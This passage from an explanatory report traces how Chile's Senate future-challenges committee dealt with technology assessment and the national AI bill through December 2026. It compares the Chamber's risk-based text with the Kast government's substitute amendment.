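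The agency the senators proposed would mainly strengthen the government's ability to plan. Legislators would still rely on the ATP for their own analysis of new technologies.

### Technology assessment in other Latin American parliaments

The best evidence that Chile had spread technology assessment (TA) in the region would be another parliament that took it up after contact with the ATP. Roberts reviewed 18 parliaments in the larger Latin American countries. At least ten had advisory offices, but only those of Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico regularly did TA-like work.

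Two of the other three offices started too early for Chile's EPTA membership to have caused them. Brazil's dates from 1993, and Mexico's from 2016, the year before the Library joined. Argentina's, which began work in 2022, is the only one that Chile's membership could have prompted. It is unlikely to be a direct copy of the ATP, because its founding statute includes TA concepts that the Chilean office did not have when it started, though Argentine legislators may have consulted the Chileans. Roberts, who was the ATP's link with EPTA, does not credit Chile with any of the three, though he would have had every reason to mention it.

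Parliaments in the region learn from Chile on other subjects. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, after digitising its own archives, Chile's Chamber of Deputies gave technical help to parliaments in Argentina, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. No similarly specific account exists of parliaments learning from Chile about technology assessment.

Roberts reports that Mexico's technology assessment office, INCyTU, no longer functions and that traditional research departments inside the legislature have taken over its work. This presumably explains why EPTA's current membership list leaves it out. An older list on the network's page of organisational rules still includes INCyTU, but that list is out of date. It also includes a Russian office that is no longer on the current list, and it omits Lithuania, which has since joined.

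In March 2025, Medina Vásquez presented Chile's and Uruguay's committees to Mexico's Senate as successful examples. Mexico's legislature had recently lost its technology assessment office. His slides covered foresight at length but did not mention technology assessment.

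## The committee and Chile's AI bill, 2019 to December 2026

The committee first took up artificial intelligence in 2019, when it campaigned for a national strategy. It now has to recommend a text for Chile's AI bill, and it has two very different versions to choose from. The Chamber of Deputies passed the first, modelled on the EU's AI Act, in 2025. The government of President José Antonio Kast filed the second as a replacement on 4 December 2026.

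### The 2019 report and the national AI policy

In September 2019 the committee published *Inteligencia artificial para Chile* (Comisión Desafíos del Futuro del Senado, 2019), with a subtitle about the urgency of developing an AI strategy. About a hundred experts worked on it for seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from AC3E, a university engineering centre. José Rodríguez, a researcher at AC3E, led the ten academics who drafted the proposal.

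Girardi's claim that this document laid the foundations of Chile's AI policy does not quite fit the dates. Piñera ordered a national AI strategy in August 2019, according to MinCiencia's *Consulta pública de inteligencia artificial* (2021), and the committee's report is dated a month later. The finished report came too late to influence the order, but the committee may still have done so, because its experts had been working since early that year and the government probably knew about them.

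After that, the committee and the government shared some experts. In El Mercurio's *Científicos analizan el tsunami cultural que depara la inteligencia artificial* (2019), three scientists said they would attend meetings of the president's AI committee while continuing to work with the senators. They wanted Chile to set targets and spend money, for instance on university chairs in AI. One of them pointed to France, which was investing €1.5 billion.

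MinCiencia launched the ten-year National AI Policy in 2021 at a ceremony attended by senators from the committee, Radio Antillanca reported. The policy met the committee's main demand, that Chile have an AI strategy. It is unclear which of its measures, if any, came from the committee's report. The decree approving the policy, published in the official gazette (Diario Oficial, 2021), cites the government's general science policy, which had already called for an AI policy and action plan.

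The government replaced the 2021 policy in January 2025, according to *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a paper by the Library's research service, the ATP. One aim of the updated policy is a comprehensive set of rules for AI systems, which the AI bill is meant to provide.

### From the deputies' motion to the Senate

Eight deputies from several parties introduced the first version of the bill (15.869-19) on 24 April 2023, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). They acknowledge in their motion that they based it on the European regulation, which was then still a draft (Diario Constitucional, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, 2024).

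The same year, the Senate committee convened a new group of more than 100 specialists, divided into five subgroups. Etcheverry (2024), then science minister, told a business audience that the government had considered both this group's work and the deputies' motion when it wrote its own bill and updated the AI policy.

President Gabriel Boric's government introduced that bill (16.821-19) on 7 May 2024, and Congress merged it with the deputies' motion. *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a government presentation published by the Santiago Chamber of Commerce, lists the committee's work among the bill's sources, alongside European rules and principles from UNESCO and the OECD.

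The government's bill proposed a framework law, meaning a single law covering AI in every field, based on risk levels. In 2023 the committee had concluded that Chile was not ready for a framework law, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique of the bill from the Catholic University. The committee wanted Congress to look at how AI affected existing laws and find the ones that no longer fitted. Its experts agreed on regulating some basic principles, but they also discussed replacing risk levels with rules about the harm that AI causes.

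The bill shrank from 32 permanent articles to 18 in the Chamber of Deputies, where the government amended it five times. The version that reached the Senate no longer included a proposed technical advisory council on AI or an exception that would have let AI developers use copyrighted works. SCD, which represents Chilean songwriters and performers, recalled in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (2026) that a committee had unanimously rejected even a version of the exception limited to research and non-profit use.

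The Chamber's committee on the future and science, which is separate from the Senate's, approved the bill in May 2025. The full Chamber passed it later that year, and it had reached the Senate by December.

In July 2026 deputies also approved in general, with 128 votes, a bill against deepfakes that would recognise a "right to digital integrity", according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). That bill is separate from the one before the Senate committee, though the two are easy to confuse.

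### The text that reached the committee

Like the EU's AI Act, the Chamber's text imposes more duties on a system the more harm it could do. Article 6 divides uses of AI into four categories:

1. **Unacceptable risk:** uses incompatible with fundamental rights. Nobody may sell, distribute or put into service a system intended for them. Examples include social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, recognising people's faces or other physical features remotely and in real time in public places.
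2. **High risk:** uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, especially if the system fails or somebody uses it improperly. Systems used in education, employment, health and public order face strict limits and extra duties.
3. **Limited risk:** uses with a minor risk of manipulating, deceiving or misleading the people who interact with the system. Customer service chatbots are a likely example.
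4. **No evident risk:** everything else.

The rules cover companies that supply, import or distribute AI systems and organisations that use them, including foreign ones domiciled in Chile, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026).

The supervisor would be the Personal Data Protection Agency, which Congress created in a 2024 law. The bill provides for audits of high-risk systems and fines of up to 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit indexed to inflation. At December 2026 values (72,802 pesos per UTM and 1,027.82 pesos per dollar), the maximum is about 1.46 billion pesos, or US$1.42 million. That could ruin a small Chilean company but would have little effect on a global technology firm.

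The bill also allows sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision. Boric's government said these would let small companies and start-ups learn from their mistakes without facing penalties.

The bill's stated subject is the uses of AI, but it defines "use" broadly, to include developing, testing and validating a system. A company could therefore have duties before it has a product or a customer, which helps explain why opponents see the bill as a burden on experimentation.

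### How the government came to replace it

When the committee took up the bill in 2026, none of the senators who had sponsored the 2019 report was still a member. Senator Rojo Edwards chaired the committee, and Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón sat on it. Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, wanted to replace the bill's whole text.

On 30 August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the government would file a substitute amendment "in the coming days". Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruent" and looked to the United States and Singapore for a model that encouraged investment. The government filed no amendment in September. On 22 September it was still preparing one while Lincolao led a delegation to Washington that visited the White House and NASA (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa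 Blanca*, 2026).

The committee eventually stopped waiting and by early November had unanimously approved the Chamber's bill in general, CNN Chile reported. This left the bill ready for the full Senate. The committee provisionally gave senators and the government until 4 December to propose amendments.

In the vote, the committee agreed only that Congress should legislate on AI. It did not endorse the four risk levels, the bans or the fines, so a senator who preferred Lincolao's approach could consistently vote yes. The deadline probably mattered more in practice, because it gave the government a date by which to produce its text.

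It also had to settle an internal argument over Lincolao's draft. Kast's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that manages the government's legislative agenda had raised technical, legal and fiscal objections, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), published on 4 November.

The main fiscal objection was to a proposal to give technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation, which would let them deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once. Companies normally spread this deduction over several years. The state would recover much of the tax later but would collect less in the first years.

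The government filed its amendment on Friday 4 December, the last day to do so. The amendment left tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026). This suggests the finance ministry got its way on depreciation, at least for now.

### The two texts compared

| | Chamber's text | Government's substitute |
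|---|---|---|
| **Prior authorisation** | None, according to Boric's science ministry, but high-risk systems must meet legal requirements | None |
| **Risk categories** | Four, with a ban on the most dangerous uses | None, according to Lincolao's plans in October |
| **Duties of the state** | Mostly general: promote AI and its infrastructure, and respect rights | A central subject of the law |
| **Sanctions** | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM | Left to general laws and those for each sector |

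The government presents the absence of prior authorisation as a main feature of its text, but the difference from Boric's bill may be small. Boric's science ministry maintained that its bill did not require companies to ask permission either. Critics such as Amunátegui and colleagues reply that a company would still have to work out its risk category and duties before entering the market. That is a real burden, though different from waiting for a licence.

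The larger change removes the risk categories and the fines specific to AI. Removing the categories would presumably also remove the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation, unless the government has put them elsewhere in its text.

The emphasis on the state could be an improvement. Official use of AI in Chile now depends mainly on guidelines and ethical codes, as Guerra found. MinCiencia sent its guidelines to 309 public bodies in 2023, and the Transparency Council has recommended that agencies disclose how their automated systems work. It is unclear how far the amendment makes duties like these binding, but if it does, people who apply for a subsidy or a school place could gain protection they lack.

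The choice could matter, for example, if a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants and the program gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

Under the Chamber's text, the program would almost certainly count as high-risk because it affects employment. The supermarket and the software company could start using it without permission, but they would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The supervisor could audit the program and fine the companies. A rejected candidate would receive none of that money, and the bill provides no other compensation, so she would have to sue under ordinary law.

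Under the substitute, the program would have no special status, so any penalty would have to come from another law. The candidate would still have some protection from Chile's anti-discrimination law and from the 2024 data protection law, which covers the personal information the program processes. But she might never learn that a program had ranked her, and she would find it hard to prove bias from a single rejection. An audit could check for bias by comparing thousands of candidates.

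If she had applied to a ministry instead of a supermarket, the state's new duties might help her. The substitute could therefore leave private-sector job applicants with less protection than public-sector ones.

### The argument over the European model

Lincolao's main argument is that rules based on preventing risk will leave Chile watching other countries develop AI. In *Ximena Lincolao*, an interview in La Tercera (Gómez, 2026), she called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and said that "fear paralyses". Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reports that she wanted a law that allowed development, testing and experimentation at every level. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response, including what people could teach themselves from YouTube.

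Amunátegui and colleagues make a more detailed case against the Chamber's text. They compare an AI framework law to a "framework law of electricity", arguing that the risks of a general-purpose technology depend on how people use it. A chatbot that answers customers' questions, for instance, is much less dangerous than one that assists surgeons. This example is weaker than it first appears, because the bill classifies uses and could put the two chatbots in different categories. The argument is stronger for companies that build general-purpose models, because they cannot know in advance every way customers will use their models.

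Their objections about enforcement are stronger. The bill gives the data protection agency a large new job without clearly providing the money for it. The specialists whom the ATP consulted in June 2024 also doubted that the agency could supervise these systems, and some feared that companies would not declare that they were using AI. But the substitute has a similar problem, because a bank regulator or labour inspector dealing with a biased program would also need staff who can examine it.

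It is harder to establish whether the European model deters innovation. Amunátegui and colleagues cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which warned that overlapping rules and higher costs could shut European firms out of early AI innovation. The warning was a forecast, and the EU was still phasing in its law when they wrote. Chile also has a much smaller AI industry and fewer resources for supervision, so the European experience may be a poor guide to the effects in Chile.

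They would replace the risk categories with separate rules for each sector and common technical standards for building AI. A company certified under a recognised international standard would be legally presumed to have taken proper care. This would give companies certainty, but it could make it harder for the rejected job applicant to win in court.

The government's substitute shares much with this proposal, including the removal of risk categories and AI-specific penalties. But it is still a framework law, an approach that Amunátegui and colleagues consider a mistake and that the committee itself advised against in 2023.

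Supporters of the Chamber's approach worry about what Chile would lose. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026), experts said the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Boric's government had argued that AI was spreading into critical sectors and threatened fundamental rights, and that clear rules would encourage innovation by giving people confidence in the technology. In a newspaper column, *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) took a middle position, arguing that Chile needs a model that protects people and lets the country build its own AI capabilities.

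The committee's earlier work offers some support for the worry about general laws. In the Emotiv case, the Supreme Court had to improvise because Congress had not passed the detailed rules that Law 21.383 called for. A flexible AI law could lead to similar surprises in court, which would hurt companies as well as the public.

### What happens next

The substitute has to keep the original bill's fundamental ideas. The government can reasonably argue that its version does, even though it drops the bill's risk categories, because Article 1 of the Chamber's text lists promoting AI as one of the bill's aims, alongside regulating its uses and protecting rights.

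It is unclear whether the full Senate had approved the bill in general by 4 December. As of 7 December, the latest known step was the filing of the substitute. If the Senate adopts the government's text, the bill will return to the Chamber of Deputies, which passed the European-style version in 2025.
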